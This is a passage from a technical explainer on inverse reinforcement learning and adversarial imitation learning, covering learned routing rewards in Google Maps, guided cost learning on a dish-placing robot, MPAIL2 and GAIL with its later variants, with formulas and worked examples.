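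Exact match is a strict test because a predicted route that differs in one segment out of 100 counts as a failure. The average overlap between predicted and real routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For two-wheelers, exact matches rose by 24.1%. Barnes describes this figure as global too, but the paper's two-wheeler data covered only the nine metropolitan areas.

### What the per-road numbers learned

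The per-road corrections start at zero, and training penalises their absolute values, much as Ng and Russell's linear program did. A road should therefore get a large correction only if drivers treat it very differently from what its features suggest. Barnes and colleagues looked up the largest corrections in several regions and found errors in the map.

In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it has a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive correction for the road. In Spokane, Washington, the map showed a road as open to cars, but flexible posts block it, so the model learned a large negative correction. A road in Syracuse was similar to the one in Nottingham, but it does close occasionally.

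None of these numbers describes what drivers want. In Nottingham, the reward made up for a missing feature, whether the gate is open, which would have explained drivers' choice. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, warn that a flexible reward can absorb omitted facts, legal restrictions and sensor errors. They recommend recording a known closure in the map itself, since the planner can still choose a closed road if it carries only a finite penalty. Large per-road corrections are useful for finding roads where the map needs fixing.

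The corrections also limit where the reward can be used. A new road has no correction, and if the Nottingham gate began to close at night, Google Maps would keep sending drivers there because of the old bonus until the next training run. The reward is better at picking the best route than at predicting how often drivers take each one. When Barnes and colleagues used per-road numbers without the neural network, the share of exact matches rose from 45.5% to 49.3%, but the average log probability of the real routes fell from −3.9 to −26.7. With the network, it was −2.9 in the nine areas and −8.2 worldwide.

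### Favourable conditions and later work

Few other problems suit IRL this well. The map supplies deterministic dynamics, so training needs no interactions with the environment, and Dijkstra's algorithm solves each planning problem exactly and quickly. Demonstrations are plentiful because navigation produces them as a by-product. The regions and the compression would carry over to many other planning problems, but RHIP needs a fast way to compute its starting values, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have.

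Another weakness is that the demonstrations came from people using a navigation app, many of whom presumably took the route it suggested. Tran and colleagues object that such routes do not necessarily reveal what the population prefers. Some of the learned reward may reproduce Google's earlier routing, and outsiders cannot check because privacy rules prevent the release of the data.

Barnes nevertheless reports that the learned reward brought improvements for Google Maps users in live experiments, but gives no figures. In their August 2026 review, Tran and colleagues still cite the system as the example of inverse planning on graphs with hundreds of millions of states. Across the field, they find little evidence that learned rewards predict how people respond to a real toll or road closure, or that the rewards transfer to another network. Predicting the effect of a closure also requires a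 model of congestion, because drivers who avoid the closed road add traffic to other roads.

Barnes and colleagues had named personal preferences as a possible next step. According to Google, its other navigation app, Waze, began suggesting routes based on a user's previous trips in July 2026. For example, it can suggest highways to people who prefer them to local streets with many stops. The feature requires enough past drives and doesn't work in every area, according to Google's *Get personalized navigation*. Mehta (2026) describes the feature in *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini* but doesn't name the method behind it, so Waze may or may not use IRL for this.

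Google also has aims that drivers' recorded trips cannot reveal. Arora and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Introducing Mobility AI*, describe research on routes that make the whole road network more efficient and reduce costs to society. A recording of a driver taking a short cut through a residential street shows that the short cut saves time but contains no information about the people who live there.

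## A robot arm placing dishes: learning the cost and the policy together

A robot that puts plates into a dish rack has neither the known dynamics nor the fast planner that Google Maps had. Nobody can write down exactly how a plate behaves when it touches the rack, and the robot must set the torques of seven motors 20 times per second.

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught this task to a PR2, a two-armed research robot, at the University of California, Berkeley. They first tried to write a cost function by hand, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate during training. Their method, guided cost learning, learns the cost from demonstrations while training the policy. The plate task took 90 practice runs of five seconds each.

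### Unknown dynamics and hand-made features

The method builds on maximum entropy IRL, which gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. Here c is the total cost, and the partition function Z sums exp(−c) over every motion the arm could make. The sweeps that Ziebart and colleagues used for Pittsburgh cannot compute Z for an arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics.

Choosing the features is a separate problem. Finn and colleagues cite a table tennis project whose features included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. If an engineer has to think of such details for every task, they still have to do much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

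Earlier researchers had solved parts of this. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, assume only that small changes to the expert's motion would make it worse. They replace the total reward near each demonstration with a quadratic curve, which gives the log probability of the expert's actions a simple formula:

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

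Here d is the number of action values in the demonstration, g is the slope of the total reward as these values change, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The formula gives higher scores to rewards that put the demonstration near the top of a steep peak. Evaluating it requires no inner planning loop. On simulated arms with two to eight joints, the learned rewards hardly got worse as the number of joints grew, whereas maximum entropy IRL on a grid was impractical beyond two joints. However, the method needs known, deterministic dynamics and smooth features, and it uses no information from the distant alternatives that the expert rejected.

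Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to manage without the dynamics. They run a fixed policy, record the trajectories and give each one a weight to correct for how often that policy produces it. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its actions times the probability D of the world's responses. D appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels:

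D(τ) · U(τ) / (D(τ) · π(τ)) = U(τ) / π(τ)

where U and π are the probabilities of the actions under a baseline policy and under the sampling policy. They tested the method on ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. With ten human demonstrations and 1,000 sampled trajectories, they learned a reward that led to a success rate of 100%. But the reward had 290 hand-made features, including one that recorded whether the ball was in the cup.

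*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) applied path integral IRL to grasping. This method samples trajectories close to the demonstrations. It also relies on a list of features, although the algorithm selects the useful ones from a broad list, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *inverse optimal control* page.

Other researchers made the reward more flexible. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) learned nonlinear combinations of given features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used a neural network that can find its own features if the states form a regular grid. According to Finn and colleagues, such networks had worked only on small, synthetic problems. They wanted a neural network that computes the cost directly from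 the robot's state and needs no model of the dynamics.

### Estimating the sum from a few runs

Fitting the maximum entropy model means minimising the average cost of the demonstrations plus log Z. Let q(τ) be the probability density with which the robot's current controller produces the trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing by q turns Z into an average over the controller's own runs:

Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ

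An average can be estimated from samples, a technique called importance sampling. With N demonstrations and M sampled runs, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ c(demoᵢ) + log [ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) ]

Write wⱼ for the weight exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ). The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its contents divided by the contents, so for a network parameter θ the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = (1/N) Σ ∂c(demoᵢ)/∂θ − Σ (wⱼ / Σw) · ∂c(τⱼ)/∂θ

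Each step of gradient descent therefore lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sampled run in proportion to its share of the total weight.

Suppose the robot has made three runs, with costs of 1, 2 and 5:

| Cost | Density q | exp(−cost) | Weight w | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 3.68 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

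The estimate of Z is the average weight, 1.38. The update raises the cost of the first run far more than the cost of the others, because the first run has a low current cost and the controller rarely produces it.

Suppose these three trajectories are the only possible ones and the densities are their probabilities. The true Z is then 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.007 = 0.51, and the estimate is nearly three times that. If ten runs produce the trajectories one, three and six times, as expected on average, the estimate is exactly 0.51. But ten runs have a 35% chance of missing the best trajectory, and the estimate then averages only about 0.16.

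This is why a fixed sampling distribution fails on hard tasks. An arm moving at random will almost never slide a plate into a slot, so the samples contain almost no information about good motions, and drawing more of them hardly helps. Ideally, the robot would draw each trajectory with probability exp(−c)/Z, which is 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 in the example. Every weight would then equal Z, so a single sample would give Z exactly. But nobody can set up this distribution in advance, because it depends on the cost the robot has yet to learn.

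### Turning the loops inside out

Guided cost learning gradually approaches the ideal distribution by training the controller on the current cost. If the training minimises the expected cost minus the entropy of the trajectories, its exact solution is that ideal distribution, which is proportional to exp(−c). Training therefore improves both the robot's policy and the samples used to estimate Z.

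The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run it on the robot a few times (five in the simulated tests) and add the runs to a store.
3. Update the cost network with the gradient above, using the demonstrations and all stored runs.
4. Improve the controller by one limited step under the new cost.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end keep both the cost and the controller.

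Step 4 uses a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. It approximates the unknown dynamics with a separate linear model for each time step, fitted to the latest runs. With linear dynamics and a local quadratic approximation of the cost, a standard formula gives the best controller. The models are accurate only near the recorded motions, so the algorithm limits how much the new controller can differ from the old one. This limit also keeps the controller from changing too much in response to a poor early estimate of the cost.

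This reverses the order of Abbeel and Ng's loop, because the cost changes repeatedly within a single policy search. Updating the network takes computer time but no robot time, because it reuses stored runs. The 90 runs for the plate contain 100 steps each, or 9,000 interactions in total. The linear models deserve some of the credit for this small number, since they need few runs to improve a controller. (Alternating between a cost that separates expert from learner and a learner that closes the gap is also how generative adversarial networks train.)

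The stored runs come from many controllers, so Finn and colleagues divide by the average of the controllers' densities. They also add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without increasing the estimate of Z, so the loss can fall without limit. They estimate the demonstrations' unknown density by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to them.

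Some earlier work had suggested leaving out the importance weights. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. With the weights, the learned trajectories came close to the true mean and spread. Without them, the spread was much too large, and without the entropy term it was zero.

### Two penalties for a flexible cost

The cost network has the form

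c(x, u) = ‖A·y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where y(x) is a set of features that the network computes from the state x, and the last term penalises large torques u. In the simulated tasks, the networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. With only a few dozen demonstrations, a huge number of different costs fit. Finn and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the loss:

smoothness: Σ [ (c(t+1) − c(t)) − (c(t) − c(t−1)) ]²

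progress: Σ [ max(0, c(t) − c(t−1) − 1) ]²

The smoothness penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The progress penalty applies only to demonstrations, and only when the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step. For example, both penalties are zero for a demonstration whose cost falls steadily from 10 to 8, 6 and 4. If the cost instead goes from 10 to 9, 3 and 6, the smoothness penalty is 25 + 81 = 106 and the progress penalty is 4.

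The smoothness penalty helped significantly in every simulated test, and without it the arm never got a peg into its hole. The progress penalty helped in three of four settings. It suits tasks that end at a goal, such as placing a plate, but not motorway driving, where the cost need not fall over time. The engineer no longer has to list features but still has to know what kind of task the robot faces.

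### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues first compared guided cost learning with relative entropy and path integral IRL on three simulated tasks: moving a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. All three methods used neural network cost functions, so they differed mainly in where their samples came from. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than the other two. Giving those methods more samples usually didn't help, because every sample came from the same distribution.

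People demonstrated both tasks on the real robot by guiding its arm by hand. The paper's appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the plate and 30 for pouring, although the main text gives 25 to 30 for both. The plate demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and the robot then practised at a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

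In the pouring task, the robot had to carry 15 almonds in a cup and pour them into a second cup, which it could locate only through the camera. A separate network, trained beforehand on 3,000 images from the demonstrations, reduced each image to a few points, and the cost network had to learn to use them. The success rate is the share of almonds that landed in the second cup, averaged over two cup positions for the neural network costs.

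| Task and method | Runs used to learn the cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, relative entropy IRL | 100 | 0% |
| Plate, guided cost learning | 90 | 100% |
| Pouring, relative entropy IRL | 150 for each position | 10% |
| Pouring, guided cost learning | 75 and 130 | 84.7% |
| Pouring, guided cost learning without a neural network | 120 | 0% |

The simpler cost in the last row was quadratic in the robot's state, which was evidently not flexible enough for pouring. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a neural network cost directly from camera pixels, but too many different costs fitted the demonstrations.

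### A cost that works without its policy

Finn and colleagues also tested whether the learned costs transfer, by keeping them fixed and training new policies for new positions. The new policies succeeded every time at placing the plate, but when pouring, they got only 34% of the almonds into the cup, compared with 84.7% when the robot kept learning the cost while practising at the new position.

The cost network for the plate task received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so moving the target changed the network's input little. This choice of input was a small piece of feature design, and it probably explains much of the transfer to new target positions. The pouring task lacked this advantage because its cost network had to locate the cup from image points.

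Finn and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the limited variety of the demonstrations. Practicing at a new position helps the algorithm learn which differences matter there, which improves the cost. They conclude that on hard tasks the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

That is a reasonable way to pour the almonds, but it gives up much of what IRL offers over behavioural cloning. The learned controller works for only one cup position, so a new position requires roughly another hundred runs on the robot, and the demonstrations are still needed. Guided cost learning therefore produced a reusable cost for the plate task, but for pouring it was mainly a good way to train policies.

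### Later work on robots

Guided cost learning also needed people who could move the robot's arm. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) learned costs from video instead. The team first trained one network to find key points in images and another to predict how the robot's actions move these points. Their algorithm plans actions under the current cost, measures how far the predicted points are from the demonstrated ones, and calculates how each cost parameter affected that error through the planning step. In a simulated comparison, the algorithm converged on a good solution, while Abbeel and Ng's method kept switching between good and bad ones. Collecting data for the prediction model also takes work, and for the more complex tasks that data came from expert demonstrations.

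Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, went back to solving a control problem for each new cost and used the solutions as samples. Early solutions are often bad in ways that help correct the cost. In a simulated reaching task, the arm at first went straight for the target and hit obstacles, which provided examples of what the cost had to prevent. Their method needed 14 trajectories and 22 seconds, compared with 20 trajectories and 100 seconds for one alternative and 55 trajectories and 51 seconds for another. However, it needs a known model of the robot and 37 hand-chosen features, the two requirements that Finn and colleagues had set out to remove.

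When they also moved the obstacles and the target, the cost that had generated the demonstration led to a collision, while the learned cost did not. This is only one example, but in this case even the "true" cost had been tuned to its original surroundings.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to update the cost as each new observation of the expert arrives, for example to anticipate an opponent. The logarithm in the guided cost learning loss gets in the way, because it ties all the samples together. They proved that, apart from a constant and terms that do not depend on the cost's parameters, the loss is never larger than

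(1/N) Σ [ c(demoᵢ) − c(sampleᵢ) ]

if the costs and sampling densities stay within fixed limits. This is a plain sum, so the algorithm can process one pair at a time and discard it. The expression is also close to Abbeel and Ng's margin between the expert's total and the learner's. In a simulated running task, the method earned on average 0.50 of the expert's reward over the whole of training, compared with −0.23 for guided cost learning. On a hopping task the figures were 0.80 and 0.69. These averages reward fast learning as well as good final behaviour, and all the methods used the same planner instead of their original ones. The tests ran only in simulation.

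Of the work on real robots, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. Its system, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks, and its demonstrations contain only the robot's sensor recordings, not the expert's actions. It learns a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change a compressed form of the camera images. Before each move, a planner tries out many action sequences in this model and scores them with the current reward. This moves much of the trial and error from the robot to the model. Training raises the reward for state changes seen in the demonstrations and lowers it for those in the robot's own runs.

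The researchers trained each task three times, with ten demonstrations for pushing and for pick-and-place and 15 for putting a mug on a plate. These are the success rates in 50 trials per task:

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing a block | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

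Training for pick-and-place took less than 40 minutes, including resets. A strong reinforcement learning method that received rewards and the expert's actions never succeeded within the same number of interactions. MPAIL2 learned to retry missed grasps, whereas the cloned policy continued the demonstrated motion after a miss.

The best versions make the method look better than it is, because the researchers found them by testing saved versions for success after training. Someone without such tests would have to use the final version, which did much worse than cloning at pushing and about the same with the mug. Han and colleagues acknowledge that performance can decay late in training and that nobody yet has a practical rule for when to stop.

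They also used the trained networks as a starting point for training the robot to push in the opposite direction. The robot reached 90% after 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes when it started from scratch. This shows that earlier learning gives the robot a head start. But the reward kept changing during this second round of training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a finished reward can train a new policy, unlike Finn and colleagues' experiment with the almonds.

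## Simulated walking robots: imitation through a classifier

Finn and colleagues suggested keeping the robot's pouring policy and discarding the cost function. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, published the same year, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants a policy should learn a cost function first. They objected that many IRL algorithms run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, yet end with a cost function that doesn't tell the learner how to act. Their method, GAIL, trains the policy directly, using a classifier to provide the learning signal. They tested it on simulated bodies, the hardest of which was a humanoid whose state consists of 376 numbers.

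### Generative adversarial networks

The training scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce images that resemble a given collection. One neural network, the generator, turns random noise into images. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. The two train in turns, the discriminator to tell the images apart and the generator to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to the police and a team of counterfeiters. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

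p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

for an image x. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the output is one half for every image. The scheme never computes a partition function, the sum that made maximum entropy IRL so expensive.

### Matching where the expert goes

Ho and Ermon's argument uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which counts how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

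ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

In the two-state world from the grid-world section, with γ = 0.9, the expert moves from A to B and stays there. Its occupancy measure is therefore 1 for moving in A, 0 for staying in A and 9 for staying in B. For a learner that moves or stays in A with equal probability and always stays in B, the values are 0.91, 0.91 and 8.18. These values also determine the learner's policy, since its chance of moving in A is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.91), or one half. Syed, Bowling and Schapire had proved that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy.

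The expected total cost of a policy is Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a), so maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the cost c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of [ −H(π) + Σ ρ_π c ] − Σ ρ_E c

where ρ_E belongs to the expert, H is the causal entropy and ψ is a penalty that keeps the cost from overfitting to a few demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the resulting cost then gives a policy. Ho and Ermon prove that the same policy solves a problem in which nobody has to find the cost first:

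minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E), where ψ*(x) = max over c of [ Σ c·x − ψ(c) ]

The function ψ* measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The original procedure chooses the cost and then the policy, while the new problem chooses them in the opposite order. Because the expression is concave in the cost and convex in the occupancy measure, both orders give the same solution.

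Without a penalty, the learner must exactly match the expert's count for every state-action pair, and it takes the highest-entropy policy that does so. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints, just as the reward weights were in the Pittsburgh model. Dual ascent, a standard way to solve such a problem, fixes the multipliers, solves the remaining problem completely, raises the multipliers of pairs the learner visits too often, lowers the others, and repeats. According to Ho and Ermon, classic IRL is a form of dual ascent. The method is efficient when the problem with fixed multipliers is easy, but here it isn't, because each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

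Exact matching would also fail with few recordings. Most pairs of state and action never appear in the demonstrations, so the learner would have to avoid them all. Other choices of ψ relax the match. If ψ allows only weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, the distance becomes the one Abbeel and Ng used, which can miss whatever the features leave out. Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any negative cost and averages −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's pairs. After substituting c = log D, with D between 0 and 1, the terms ρ_E log D cancel, leaving

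ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of [ Σ ρ_π log D + Σ ρ_E log(1 − D) ]

This is the objective of a classifier whose output, D(s, a), is the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the expert. Apart from a constant, the objective's maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

### Two small steps at a time

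GAIL adds a weight λ for the entropy and looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

It alternates between the two:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record what it does.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, which raises D on the learner's pairs and lowers it on the expert's.
3. Take one step on the policy to reduce the expected total of log D. This step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change at once.
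4. Return to step 1.

No step solves a complete control problem, which removes the inner loop. Guided cost learning alternates similarly, but its derivation is completely different. GAIL also needs no model of the dynamics. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022) note in *Imitation Learning* that most IRL methods before GAIL relied on such a model, but many later adversarial methods have not.

The ideal discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), and the cost is log D. If the learner visits a state-action pair three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The policy is trained to lower its cost, so it shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. For the learner that tosses a coin in A, D is 1 for staying in A and 0.48 for the other two pairs, which gives costs of 0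 and −0.74. The learner therefore stays in A less often.

Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then has the same cost, log 0.5 or about −0.69, so a new policy trained on this cost would learn nothing about the task. In practice the match is never perfect, but the remaining differences reflect the latest policy's flaws more than the expert's aims. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no usable reward function. Adversarial IRL later tried to recover one.

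### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running as a humanoid. The experts were policies they had trained with TRPO on each task's true cost. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. For comparison, they also trained policies by behavioural cloning and by the earlier method of Ho, Gupta and Ermon, which, like GAIL, improves the policy in small steps but allows only weighted sums of features as costs. They ran that method with two classes of cost, one from Abbeel and Ng and the other from Syed and Schapire.

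The table shows results on six tasks for the smallest number of demonstrations, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The last column gives the number of interactions GAIL used in training.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Abbeel and Ng's costs | Syed and Schapire's costs | GAIL | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.01 | 25 million |
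| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 25 million |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 25 million |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 0.39 | −0.46 | −1.32 | 0.76 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 75 million |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 4 | 0.82 | – | – | −0.61 | 10 million |

GAIL did best or nearly best on all five moving bodies. Its result on the humanoid is the most impressive, since cloning reached only 0.59 there even with 240 demonstrations. The weighted sums of features worked well enough on Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant. On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, cloning clearly did best with four demonstrations. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score there from −0.61 to 0.28.

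The figures for the five moving bodies come from one trained policy each, so they partly reflect luck. Cloning on Walker scored 0.89 with 11 demonstrations but only 0.24 with 25, a drop that the extra data is unlikely to explain. The demonstrations were also deliberately sparse. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), who copied the set-up for *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that it keeps only every twentieth step of a trajectory to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. GAIL's advantage over cloning is therefore largest when recordings are scarce.

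### Few demonstrations, many interactions

GAIL took 25 million simulator steps to learn from four demonstrations of 50 state-action pairs each, or 200 examples in total. Behavioral cloning learns from the same examples without any simulator steps. At 20 steps per second, the rate of the PR2 in the plate task, a real robot would need about two weeks of continuous running to take 25 million steps, and about six weeks to take the humanoid's 75 million.

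Ho and Ermon admit that GAIL is not particularly efficient in its use of interactions. It needed about as many as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost function, or roughly one reinforcement learning run with a known reward. This is far fewer than Abbeel and Ng's loop would need to train a new policy in each of 30 rounds, but still far too many for most physical robots.

Much of the waste comes from TRPO, which uses each batch of steps for one update and then throws it away. Off-policy methods store every step in a replay buffer and train on it many times. They also train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action, and use it to improve the policy. Discriminator-actor-critic, from Kostrikov and colleagues, combines GAIL's discriminator with an off-policy method and needs on average about a tenth as many interactions as GAIL. At 20 steps per second,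 a tenth of 25 million steps would still take a robot about 35 hours.

The discriminator should compare the expert with the current policy, but the buffer also contains steps from every earlier policy. Weights like those in guided cost learning could correct for this. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights make training noisy, and they found that the algorithm worked well without them.

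A similar method, SAM, uses a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, so the discriminator's gradient directly shows how a different action would change the reward. Blondé and Kalousis (2019) report in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* that SAM reaches expert performance on five tasks with one or two orders of magnitude fewer interactions than GAIL. It generally takes longer to train because it spends more time replaying old steps. They consider this worthwhile for robots and cars, where each interaction costs money and may be dangerous. GAIL may still finish training sooner in a fast simulator.

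### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's cost log D is always negative, so the corresponding reward, −log D, is always positive. Other researchers have used log(1 − D), which is always negative, or the difference of the two logarithms, which adversarial IRL uses and which can have either sign:

| Reward per step | Learner goes 3 times as often | Equally often | Expert goes 3 times as often |
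|---|---|---|---|
| −log D | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| log(1 − D) | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| log(1 − D) − log D | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

All three rank the situations in the same order but treat the end of an episode differently. When a walking robot falls over, the episode ends and it receives no more reward. With −log D, each extra step adds to the total, so the robot is rewarded for staying upright whether or not it moves like the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score and more than cloning achieved. Some of GAIL's success at walking may therefore come from the sign of its reward.

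The same reward fails when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from the same paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for going from 1 to 2, 0 for going back and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learner gains by going in circles, much like the boat in CoastRunners.

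An always negative reward instead encourages the agent to end the episode as soon as it can. Even the difference of logarithms can do this early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations and nearly every reward is negative.

Discriminator-actor-critic drops the assumption that the reward after the end of an episode is zero. It adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for this state too. If the expert finishes early, its recordings contain the absorbing state, so the discriminator can reward the learner for reaching it. The tests used a simulated arm that had to reach for blocks or push them together, with human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. With −log D and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations,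 whereas the corrected version learned quickly.

### Half a million agents

A more general complaint is that training is unstable. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long without an update to the discriminator. A discriminator that is too good also causes trouble. With only 200 expert examples, a network can memorise them and identify almost everything the learner does as the learner's. If D is 0.999 for one action and 0.99 for another that looks slightly more like the expert's, the rewards −log D differ by only 0.009, so the policy gets little guidance. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, describes a line of research on making GAIL more stable.

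Many of these improvements were hard to judge because each paper changed several things at once. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues at Google therefore built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents. They used ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations, and drew most settings at random, so a choice had to work in many combinations to look good.

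The study confirmed that off-policy methods need far fewer interactions and that absorbing states are crucial when episodes vary in length. On such tasks, −log D did much better than the other rewards when these states were left out, but lost its advantage when they were included. The discriminator needed no stabilising technique on the four easiest walking tasks. It needed one on harder tasks, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard ways to prevent overfitting in neural networks, often worked about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training. How the program rescaled its inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm.

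Orsini and colleagues found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy helped very little in most tasks, though Ho and Ermon had believed it would speed up GAIL significantly. The cloned policy was much better than a random one, but it soon deteriorated because the untrained discriminator and critic gave it poor training signals.

These findings somewhat weaken the charge of instability, since carefully chosen settings gave excellent results on the easier tasks. However, the team used each task's true reward both to measure success and to help choose the settings. Someone who uses imitation because no reward exists cannot tune an algorithm this way.

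The study also shows that results with artificial experts may not carry over to human demonstrations. On two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the team had recordings of both people and trained agents. The difference of logarithms worked best with the agents' recordings, but −log D worked best with the human ones. With human recordings, the discriminator also had to be smaller and better protected against overfitting. A learner may be unable to match people exactly because, for instance, they pause to think and vary in how long they take. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log D handles this better because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, so no single mismatch can dominate. Two tasks are too few to settle which reward is best for human data.

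### Diffusion models as discriminators

Several newer methods replace the simple classifier with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. Training adds random noise to data and teaches the network to predict that noise. The network usually predicts it well for data like its training examples and badly for other data, so its error L can indicate how expert-like an action is. *SD2AIL* (2025) averages exp(−L) over several noise levels to get D, the probability that the action came from the expert, and uses −log(1 − D) as the reward. GAIL uses the opposite convention for D. For example, if L is 0.1 at every noise level, D is 0.90 and the reward is 2.35. If L is 2 at every level, D is 0.14 and the reward is 0.15.

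The diffusion model has to keep training against the learner, as the discriminator does in GAIL. Training it only once, on the expert's data, would be simpler, but *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that the policy could then find states that look nothing like the expert's and still produce a small error. Diffusion therefore makes the discriminator more capable, but the training is still adversarial.

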